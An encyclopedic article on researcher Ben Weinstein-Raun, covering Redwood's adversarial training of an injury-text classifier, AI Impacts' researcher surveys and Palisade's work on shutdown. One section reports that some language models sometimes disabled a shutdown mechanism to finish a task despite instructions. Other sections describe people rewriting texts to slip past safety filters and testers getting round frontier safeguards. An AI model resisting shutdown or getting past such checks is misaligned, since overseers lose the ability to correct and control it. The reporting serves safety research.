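# Ben Weinstein-Raun: adversarial training and surveys of AI researchers

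## Ben Weinstein-Raun's work and public writing

Ben Weinstein-Raun is a software engineer and researcher who works on AI safety and forecasts of AI progress. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on an experiment at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, in which people tried to fool a text filter and the researchers retrained the filter on the texts that got through. That year he also helped run a survey of AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI may develop. He co-wrote the paper on that survey and its larger 2023 successor.

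The experiment examined how far training can reduce rare but serious failures in AI systems. The surveys collected researchers' forecasts of when AI will match human workers and what that will mean for humanity. Weinstein-Raun did all of this work with others. He helped ask the survey questions and analyze the replies, but the forecasts are the respondents' own.

### Career

In early 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can hack and how far people can control them, listed Weinstein-Raun as a senior researcher and as acting director of AI Impacts. It also listed, without dates, his earlier jobs as a member of the technical staff at Cruise, a self-driving car company; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on making advanced AI safe; Redwood Research; and SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous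 sequences. Palisade said he holds several patents related to autonomous vehicles.

Weinstein-Raun described his time at Cruise in a short comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Writing as bwr, the username he also has on the AI Impacts wiki, he said his two years at the company often felt like the most important so far for his personal growth. He thought he should probably have stayed another year before moving into "direct work", the movement's term for a job that tackles a problem itself rather than one that builds skills or earns money to give away.

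### Credits for the experiment and the surveys

Weinstein-Raun is one of twelve authors on Redwood's paper about the experiment. The credits for the 2022 survey are more specific. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), he and Katja Grace ran the survey. He then analyzed the data with Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier, and Stein-Perlman and Grace wrote up the results. A year-end review by Stewart and Grace (2022) words the credit slightly differently, with Grace and Stein-Perlman producing the survey "in collaboration with" Weinstein-Raun. The names may be in a different order because that credit also covers a blog post about the survey's conclusions.

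He seems not to have been on AI Impacts' staff when he did this work. Stewart and Grace name the five people AI Impacts had hired or was hiring that year, and he is not among them. The project cost around $30,000, mostly to pay participants, according to the review. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged the project, and AI Impacts expected a grant from it, but FTX collapsed before the money came.

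*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the two surveys, came out in October 2025. Five of its nine authors share equal credit: Grace, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler, Harlan Stewart, Weinstein-Raun and Richard Korzekwa. The paper lists Weinstein-Raun's affiliation as "Independent". This describes his employment, but he was not an outside check on AI Impacts, since he had run one of the group's surveys and was its acting director by early 2026.

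### Research on shutdown

At Palisade he has worked on whether AI systems allow people to switch them off. He, Jeremy Schlatter and Jeffrey Ladish published first results in July 2025 in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, a version of which is on the discussion site LessWrong with his username listed first (benwr, Schlatter and Ladish, 2025). A later journal paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reported that some language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly instructed to leave it alone.

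Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. A Google DeepMind team built a similar test and argued, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a drive to survive. When the team's prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the three models it tested complied in every trial. The Palisade researchers had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not always end it. They wrote in 2025 that they could not say for certain what caused it.

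In the 2025 post, Weinstein-Raun and his two co-authors also held that the AI models of that time posed no significant threat, because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But they believed that if a developer created superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with the understanding available in 2025, this would pose "an acute risk to human survival". They gave no probability for this. Neither the joint work nor his forum comments include his own forecast of when AI will match humans or his own estimate of the risk.

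### Comments on the EA Forum

His EA Forum profile shows eight comments. They are short, and none is about AI.

In the most argumentative of them, he objects to negative utilitarianism, the moral view that what matters is reducing suffering. Another user had asked why people reject the view or never consider it. Weinstein-Raun answered with a consequence he did not often see in writing. If happiness has no value, a negative utilitarian would rather destroy a universe full of guaranteed happiness than accept even an infinitesimal chance that a speck of dust gets into someone's eye. He added that nobody can be completely sure that a given thing does not suffer, so any universe with something in it carries some chance of suffering. By this reasoning its expected value is below zero, and an empty universe, with a value of exactly zero, is always better.

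This is an argument against the strict form of the view, in which happiness counts for nothing. People who only give suffering extra weight can accept the dust speck, because enough happiness will still outweigh it. A strict negative utilitarian could reply that any real attempt to destroy the universe would cause enormous suffering. That is a reason not to try, but they would still prefer an empty universe. Weinstein-Raun doubted that his answer would be decisive for the person who asked.

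In another comment, Weinstein-Raun suggested that true moral beliefs might bring an evolutionary benefit. He was responding to the argument in a post that knowing the moral truth has no obvious evolutionary benefit and that evolution had few ways to give humans reliable moral beliefs, so it would be a coincidence if our moral beliefs were true. He replied that there might be objective facts about which moral systems help those who hold them, and that believing in a useful system could help a person act on it. As an example, he supposed that "good" means whatever benefits your genes without benefiting you personally. People could then be right that some actions are good in the same way that they are right that some actions are helpful.

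He thought, and others had told him, that the particular version in his example fails for mathematical reasons, which he had not fully understood. His proposal makes moral beliefs reliable by tying the meaning of "good" to evolutionary benefit, and someone who thinks that moral reasons hold whatever their effect on our genes will object that this changes the subject. He allowed for a similar objection himself, since he was not sure whether his suggestion counted as "subjectivism", which the post's author found implausible.

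The other comments are mostly practical or point out gaps in someone's reasoning. When people feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators, he suggested a cheap machine to pump bag valve masks, the hand-operated devices that push air into a patient's lungs. He guessed that a competent team could build one for under $50, doubted that the US regulator would make it easy to sell to hospitals, and asked people with experience of medical devices to comment. He also disputed the claim that if everyone did only what they were best in the world at, there would be just one chef and one baker. He pointed out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, so they could not use the rule to decide what to do.

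### The ideas behind the experiment

Redwood's text filter was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It scored how likely a text was to describe an injury and blocked any text that scored above a set threshold. Such a filter sometimes blocks harmless text, and it sometimes lets harmful text through, which is called a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but blocks more harmless text.

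High-stakes reliability, the aim of the experiment, therefore requires a system to avoid even one catastrophic failure in use while still doing its intended task well. An injury in a made-up story harms nobody, but it stood in for the kind of failure that a more powerful system must not make even once.

This is hard because even rare failures become likely over many texts. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful text for every 10,000 texts it processes, and its failures are independent. The chance of no failures is about 37% over 10,000 texts (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) and less than one in 20,000 over 100,000 texts. Ordinary testing would give little warning, because someone who tried 1,000 random texts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

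An adversarial example is an input that someone finds or writes to make a model fail, such as a passage that describes an injury so indirectly that a classifier meant to detect injuries misses it. In adversarial training, researchers collect inputs on which the model fails, label them correctly and train the model on them. They can then repeat the process on the new version. If the model learns only the particular tricks it has seen, rather than something general about injuries, attackers can fool it with new ones. Redwood's classifier became harder to fool, but people could still fool it.

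### Why ask researchers about the future

No experiment can settle in advance when AI will be able to do everything that people do, but companies, universities and governments have to make decisions that depend on the answer. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They acknowledge that these researchers may lack skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course, so they treat the survey answers as one piece of evidence among others and warn against relying on them as a guide to the truth.

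The survey answers are better evidence of what the field believes than of whether those beliefs are true. AI Impacts began its series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016 and kept most of the questions in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so readers can track how opinion has changed.

The ESPAI surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because "human-level AI" is too vague for a survey question. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are also asked to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI could take over most office work and still fall short of HLMI if people remained better or cheaper at a few other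 tasks.

The surveys asked separately about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put FAOL decades later than the milestone for tasks, even though occupations consist largely of tasks and one would expect the two dates to be close. The gap may be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its meaning. To measure such effects, the surveys often gave random groups of respondents different versions of a question.

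## The experiment: training a text filter against human attackers

The Redwood researchers set out to build a system that would continue stories well and, as far as they could tell, never write an injury into one. They described the work in Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, which Weinstein-Raun co-wrote. The experiment treated an injury as the catastrophe to avoid.

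The researchers assumed that people can recognize a catastrophe if they look closely at an output, but cannot look at every output. A developer might pay people to check tens of thousands of texts during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a system might write once in use, so a classifier has to check those.

The researchers chose injuries because the task was simple enough that untrained people could spot a failure, small models could do it acceptably, and the team could aim for a level of reliability that machine learning researchers rarely study. A new sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, so even a passing hint that a character's father had died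 was a failure.

### How the system worked

The system had two models. The first, the generator, was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which the researchers trained further on fan fiction. Given a prompt of three sentences from a story, it wrote a one-sentence completion. The researchers called the prompt and completion together a snippet.

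The second model, a DeBERTa classifier with 304 million parameters, scored each snippet from 0 to 1. When it blocked a completion, the generator wrote another, a procedure called rejection sampling. After 100 rejected attempts, the system stopped and produced nothing.

To train the first version of the classifier, the researchers needed examples of injuries, which are rare in ordinary fan fiction. They searched for passages likely to describe one, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. This gave them 166,210 labeled snippets, about 10% of which described an injury. When a labeler was unsure about a snippet, the researchers counted it as describing an injury, so that the classifier would learn to be cautious.

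To set the threshold, the researchers then measured how much a strict one would reduce the quality of the writing. They asked people to compare completions from the filtered and unfiltered systems and pick the better one, counting a tie as half a win. If filtering did no harm to quality, the filtered system would win 50% of comparisons. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that it won more than 48%.

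The thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the classifier blocked any completion it scored as having more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered system won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons, depending on the version of the classifier.

At these thresholds the classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless completions. This did little damage because a story can continue in many ways and the generator could try again. Blocking harmless answers would do more damage in a task with only a few good ones, and Ziegler and colleagues said that other researchers would need to test whether strict thresholds work as well in other settings.

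### Three rounds of adversarial data

In the first round, contractors wrote adversarial examples by hand. They typed a snippet into a web page that showed its score, and could submit the snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.

For the second round, the researchers used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to paraphrase the handwritten examples. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them. This produced 12,514 training snippets, of which only 21% were injurious.

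In the third round, contractors rewrote snippets using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. They produced 4,904 training snippets, 62% of them injurious.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers learned from the same number of examples. Any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

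### Harder to fool

The researchers measured robustness mainly by how long contractors took to find a snippet that described an injury but got past the classifier. In the main test, contractors attacked a different classifier each day, in random order, without knowing which one. Other people then checked that the snippets described injuries. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the rewriting tool.

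| Average time to find a failure (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. Without the tool, the time increased 2.2-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The intervals are narrow enough to show a real improvement against these contractors, but someone with the tool could still expect to break the best classifier in under half an hour.

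The researchers also tested each classifier on the snippets that the others had missed. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that earlier versions had missed, and the earlier versions usually missed the snippets that the final one did. So the training seems to have removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

### No measurable gain on ordinary text

The researchers also collected 100,033 snippets from random stories, without searching for injuries. People labeled 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, as injurious. The classifier trained with only the handwritten examples missed three of these injuries, and each of the other classifiers missed two.

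These counts do not directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because the test used one completion for each prompt, while the real system keeps trying until the classifier accepts one. Suppose the classifier accepts only 2% of the completions for a violent scene. That scene has a 2% chance of adding a text to the accepted pool in the test, but about an 87% chance of producing an output in use, where the system makes up to 100 attempts. A simple count would therefore give too little weight to difficult scenes, where the classifier may be more likely to miss an injury.

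Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each accepted snippet by one divided by its prompt's acceptance rate, which they estimated from 100 fresh completions. A prompt whose completions always pass has a weight of 1, and one whose completions pass 2% of the time has a weight of 50. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the accepted snippets that describe injuries, divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets:

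F = Σ w(x)c(x, y) / Σ w(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the completion, w is the weight, and c is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise.

For example, take 50 calm prompts whose completions always pass and 50 violent prompts whose completions pass 2% of the time. A test with one completion per prompt would yield 50 accepted calm snippets and, on average, one accepted violent snippet. If the violent one describes an injury, a simple count gives a failure rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%. The weighted estimate is 50 in 100, or 50%, because it counts that snippet 50 times, once for each violent prompt.

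With this method, the estimated failure rate was 3.0 in 100,000 for the baseline classifier (95% interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 in 100,000 for the final one (0 to 5.6). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the test cannot show whether adversarial training helped or hurt on ordinary text. Telling two such rates apart with separate tests would require at least about three million outputs per classifier.

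Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The weights add up to roughly 100,000, an average of about one per prompt, so one more missed injury on a prompt with a weight of 50 would have raised the final estimate from about 2 to about 52 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged they might have missed a few such cases, in which case the true failure rate could be substantially higher.

The test still shows that filtering worked well on ordinary stories. Without a filter, 2.4% of completions described an injury, about 800 times the estimated rate with the baseline classifier. But the baseline had no adversarial training, so this reduction came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold.

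### What the attacks left untested

The doubling in attack time is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks. The contractors used much the same tool and methods for the training data and the test, which produced similar attacks, so the classifier may have learned little more than how to catch the kinds of attacks these contractors wrote.

Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline. The researchers had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, which favored vague hints over plain descriptions. Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company, labelers of the test data could not answer "Unsure", so many doubtful snippets were labeled as injuries.

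The researchers could find worse failures themselves. After about an hour with the tool, one of them produced a snippet in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, but their failures were mostly mild, so that average doesn't measure how long a more skilled attacker would need to find a serious one.

The team also tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples, which could have provided many more attacks. No program could reliably detect whether a text described an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. These texts were often harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and they were too similar to each other. The team dropped the approach without rigorously measuring how well it worked.

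### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a much less favorable account of the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the name dmz (2022). He said that the tone of Redwood's original blog post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. He did not withdraw the measurements, but he said that the classifier was not adversarially robust and that adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random text nor eliminated the worst failures.

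He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. A follow-up check showed that it had learned little from those attacks. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of the strict one, the classifier passed more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most such rewrites described injuries. Ziegler thought the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

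After the paper came out, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write another obvious failure, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but recognized it when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, another of the paper's authors, replied that a different model would naturally get this example right, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. He argued that the useful test is how easily someone can find a failure by attacking the new model itself. Pope's result therefore doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning makes a filter robust.

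Ziegler thought the team's own choices could explain the weak results, so he did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails. He suggested training on the worst failures and updating the classifier much more often, so that attackers could not keep using the same tricks.

He also criticized the task because Redwood's classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, a mistake that a larger model would make less often. The catastrophes that worried the team most would require skill, such as an AI system hacking into the data center that runs it. Making a filter better at reading would teach researchers little about how to stop a capable system from doing that. Ziegler proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them, so that only a model capable of describing an injury could fail.

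### Later filters

AI companies now use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the improved version, which checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs very little compute monitors the language model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier.

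In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 version. Redwood could block a quarter of harmless completions because its generator could produce another, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the newer system, in roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The 30 hours is not comparable to the 26 minutes in Redwood's test, because Redwood's contractors needed only one bad sentence, while a serious weakness in Anthropic's test had to yield detailed answers to more than five questions.

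One success is also too few to tell whether the system is more robust than the previous version, in which attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would find one or two in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues say that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

Government testers have also found that safeguards are improving but can still be beaten. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, expert testers took 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They eventually succeeded against every system they tested. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributed the differences mainly to how much effort developers had put into defenses.

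### Measuring rare failures

Redwood's other problem was that random testing could not distinguish between very reliable classifiers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test query by estimating the probability that it would produce a bad answer, even if the model usually answered it safely. They then used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be.

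To do this, the researchers converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model, as Redwood's contractors did.

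In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used weights in a way similar to Redwood's correction. They altered a model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would show no failure about 95% of the time. Their method needs access to the model's internal workings and relies on another AI model, which can make mistakes, to judge which answers are harmful.

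Ziegler and colleagues had suggested a different technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common steps. If an event takes five steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a 1 in 100,000 chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapted the technique to small language models and estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. The event it measured was the model producing a particular word or word fragment, which is much easier to check than whether a story contains an injury. The adapted method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but another method that tended to overestimate did better when missing a danger counted as the worse error.

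## The surveys: when researchers expect AI to match humans

Nobody can yet check forecasts of human-level AI the way Redwood could check its classifier against labeled texts, so the forecasts' value depends on who answered the surveys, exactly what they were asked, and how AI Impacts combined their answers.

### Who answered

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It randomly split the list with another team that was running its own survey, and emailed about 4,271 of the researchers in its half. It received 738 responses (17%), though only 73% of respondents finished the survey.

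The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences and a journal. AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. That October, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them finished the survey.

Most respondents took the roughly 16-minute survey for a reward. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

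The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about subjects such as AI risk would not influence whether they took part. But the emails also linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the organizers, so recipients could find out more.

### Did the people who replied differ from the rest?

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. The results could still be biased if the 85% who did not reply hold different views.

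To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, the survey team used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

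Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link to a person's forecasts. One exception was place of study, as respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If people in Asia and people who studied there are roughly the same group, giving them their full weight would bring the combined forecast forward by about a year at most.

Grace and colleagues also considered whether the survey had mainly attracted people with a strong interest in the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, on when machines could fully replace AI researchers.

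These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can only detect differences that show up in public records or in the answers themselves. Professors of the same age, country and citation count may disagree about AI, and those who find such forecasts silly may be less likely to answer the survey.

### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The other half estimated the probability that AI would reach it within three fixed periods. For HLMI, these were 10, 20 and 40 years from the date of the survey. Other milestones used 50 years instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable.

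The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, with one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about. The researchers then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

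A small example shows how the method treats disagreement. Suppose three people have gamma curves with a shape of 1, which makes them exponential curves, and that their medians are 5, 10 and 200 years. For a person with median m, the probability that the milestone arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The average of the three curves is

F(t) = 1 − [2^(−t/5) + 2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/200)] / 3

The average of the three people's probabilities reaches 50% after about 13.5 years, when their individual probabilities are 85%, 61% and 5%. The mean of their three medians, by contrast, would be about 72 years. If the most sceptical person had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the 50% point would move by less than a year, to about 14.4 years. So it mattered little that the researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years.

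The sceptic has much more influence on the later part of the curve. The average takes about 147 years to reach 80%, because two people who are almost certain can raise it to only about two thirds on their own. If the researchers had used the median probability for each year instead of the mean, the combined curve would have reached 50% after 10 years and 80% after about 23.

The same thing happens with the real data. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the averaged curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. He preferred the median to the mean, but had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

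He also criticized the gamma curves. A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot usually pass through three points, and the fitting method sometimes matched two of a person's answers and ignored the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by his measure. But when he replaced them with curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

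### The forecasts

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The date for FAOL came forward by 48 years, after moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022. (AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.)

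The larger sample does not explain the shift. In 2023, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the 2022 survey, gave almost the same HLMI date as people who had published only at the other venues. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who had given dates rather than probabilities. After they excluded the most extreme answers, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

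The single date summarizes very different forecasts. Asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, at least 15% of respondents said 10% or less and at least 15% said 95% or more, according to Adamczewski's tables. The large sample makes the estimate of the average opinion quite precise, but it does not reduce this disagreement.

The researchers also estimated timelines less directly, by asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would, at the same rate, need ten more. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL, though reaching human level in one area is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in all of them.

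### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who filled in probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057. The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the question.

The individual answers contradict each other. The median answer was 20 years when the question was how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, but 30% when the question was how likely HLMI was within 20 years.

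Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible explanation is that respondents take their sense of scale from the numbers in the question. A person with no firm opinion who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may spread rising probabilities across them. The median answers, 10%, 30% and 50%, fit this pattern. The same person, asked when the chance will reach 50%, may give a round number that feels like a fairly long time, such as 20 years.

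The pattern also appeared in 2016 and 2022. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues said they did not know which version was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two quite different answers. The shift to earlier dates since 2022 is better supported, because even the longer 2023 answer, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

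### Asking about tasks or occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, at 69 years. Taken literally, the two forecasts imply several decades in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but nobody could build machines to do every job.

Different people answered the two questions, so the answers don't show that any one person held both views. But the researchers again assigned the questions at random, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

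Grace and colleagues offer several other possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

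Respondents expected the full automation of surgeons and AI researchers to come later than HLMI, even though HLMI covers everything that people in those jobs do. The gap therefore appears even when people think about one familiar job, including their own, so it does not come only from imagining some obscure last occupation. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

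Other writers have mostly repeated the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader who sees only "2047" misses the researchers' later forecast for FAOL. Adamczewski suggested treating the two questions as versions of the same one and giving their answers equal weight in a pooled forecast. With his other changes, this gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was only moderately confident that pooling was right, and the result depends heavily on it.

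### Forecasts for particular tasks

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chose to. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. For example, they expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that handles payments and improve an open-source language model with further training.

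Of the 32 tasks in both recent surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and forecasts for 11 moved later, with an average change of only one year. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. People who cite the 13-year change in HLMI rarely mention this longer comparison.

So by 2023, researchers thought the 2016 forecasts for most of these tasks had been too early, even though they now expected HLMI earlier. Part of the reason may be that the survey kept every old task, including any that AI could arguably do already, and respondents could only give future dates. If the 2016 respondents had expected AI to do a task by 2022, anyone who thought in 2023 that it still couldn't quite do it had to give a later date. Still, the result doesn't fit the idea that AI always arrives sooner than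 experts expect.

### The tasks expected to take longest

The preprint lists the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer than ten years. Three of them concern mathematics and AI research. Comparing these forecasts with events requires close attention to how the survey worded the tasks.

**A long-unsolved mathematical problem (27 years, or about 2050).** The survey described an AI that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". Those are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. Under this wording, a proof that a mathematician found with an AI's help would not count.

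Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a separate expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. The survey's question did not count helping a human mathematician, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable.

**Publishable theorems (22 years, or about 2045).** The AI must come up with theorems worthy of top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously", so a single proof of a conjecture posed by people would not be enough. Respondents still expected this sooner than solving a famous problem, which sounds harder.

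**A machine learning paper (19 years, or about 2042).** The AI receives a one-sentence research question, carries out a study and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference, all without further help. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a published study sooner, in 12 years. Replication doesn't require designing a study, which may explain the seven-year difference.

The forecasts also imply an order of milestones, which can be tested before the forecast dates arrive. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem about 20 years after writing a bestselling novel and eight years after writing a good machine learning paper.

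### The missing 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, someone asked for recent surveys of AI researchers in a forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal paper that followed in October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the latest published timelines in the series date from October 2023.

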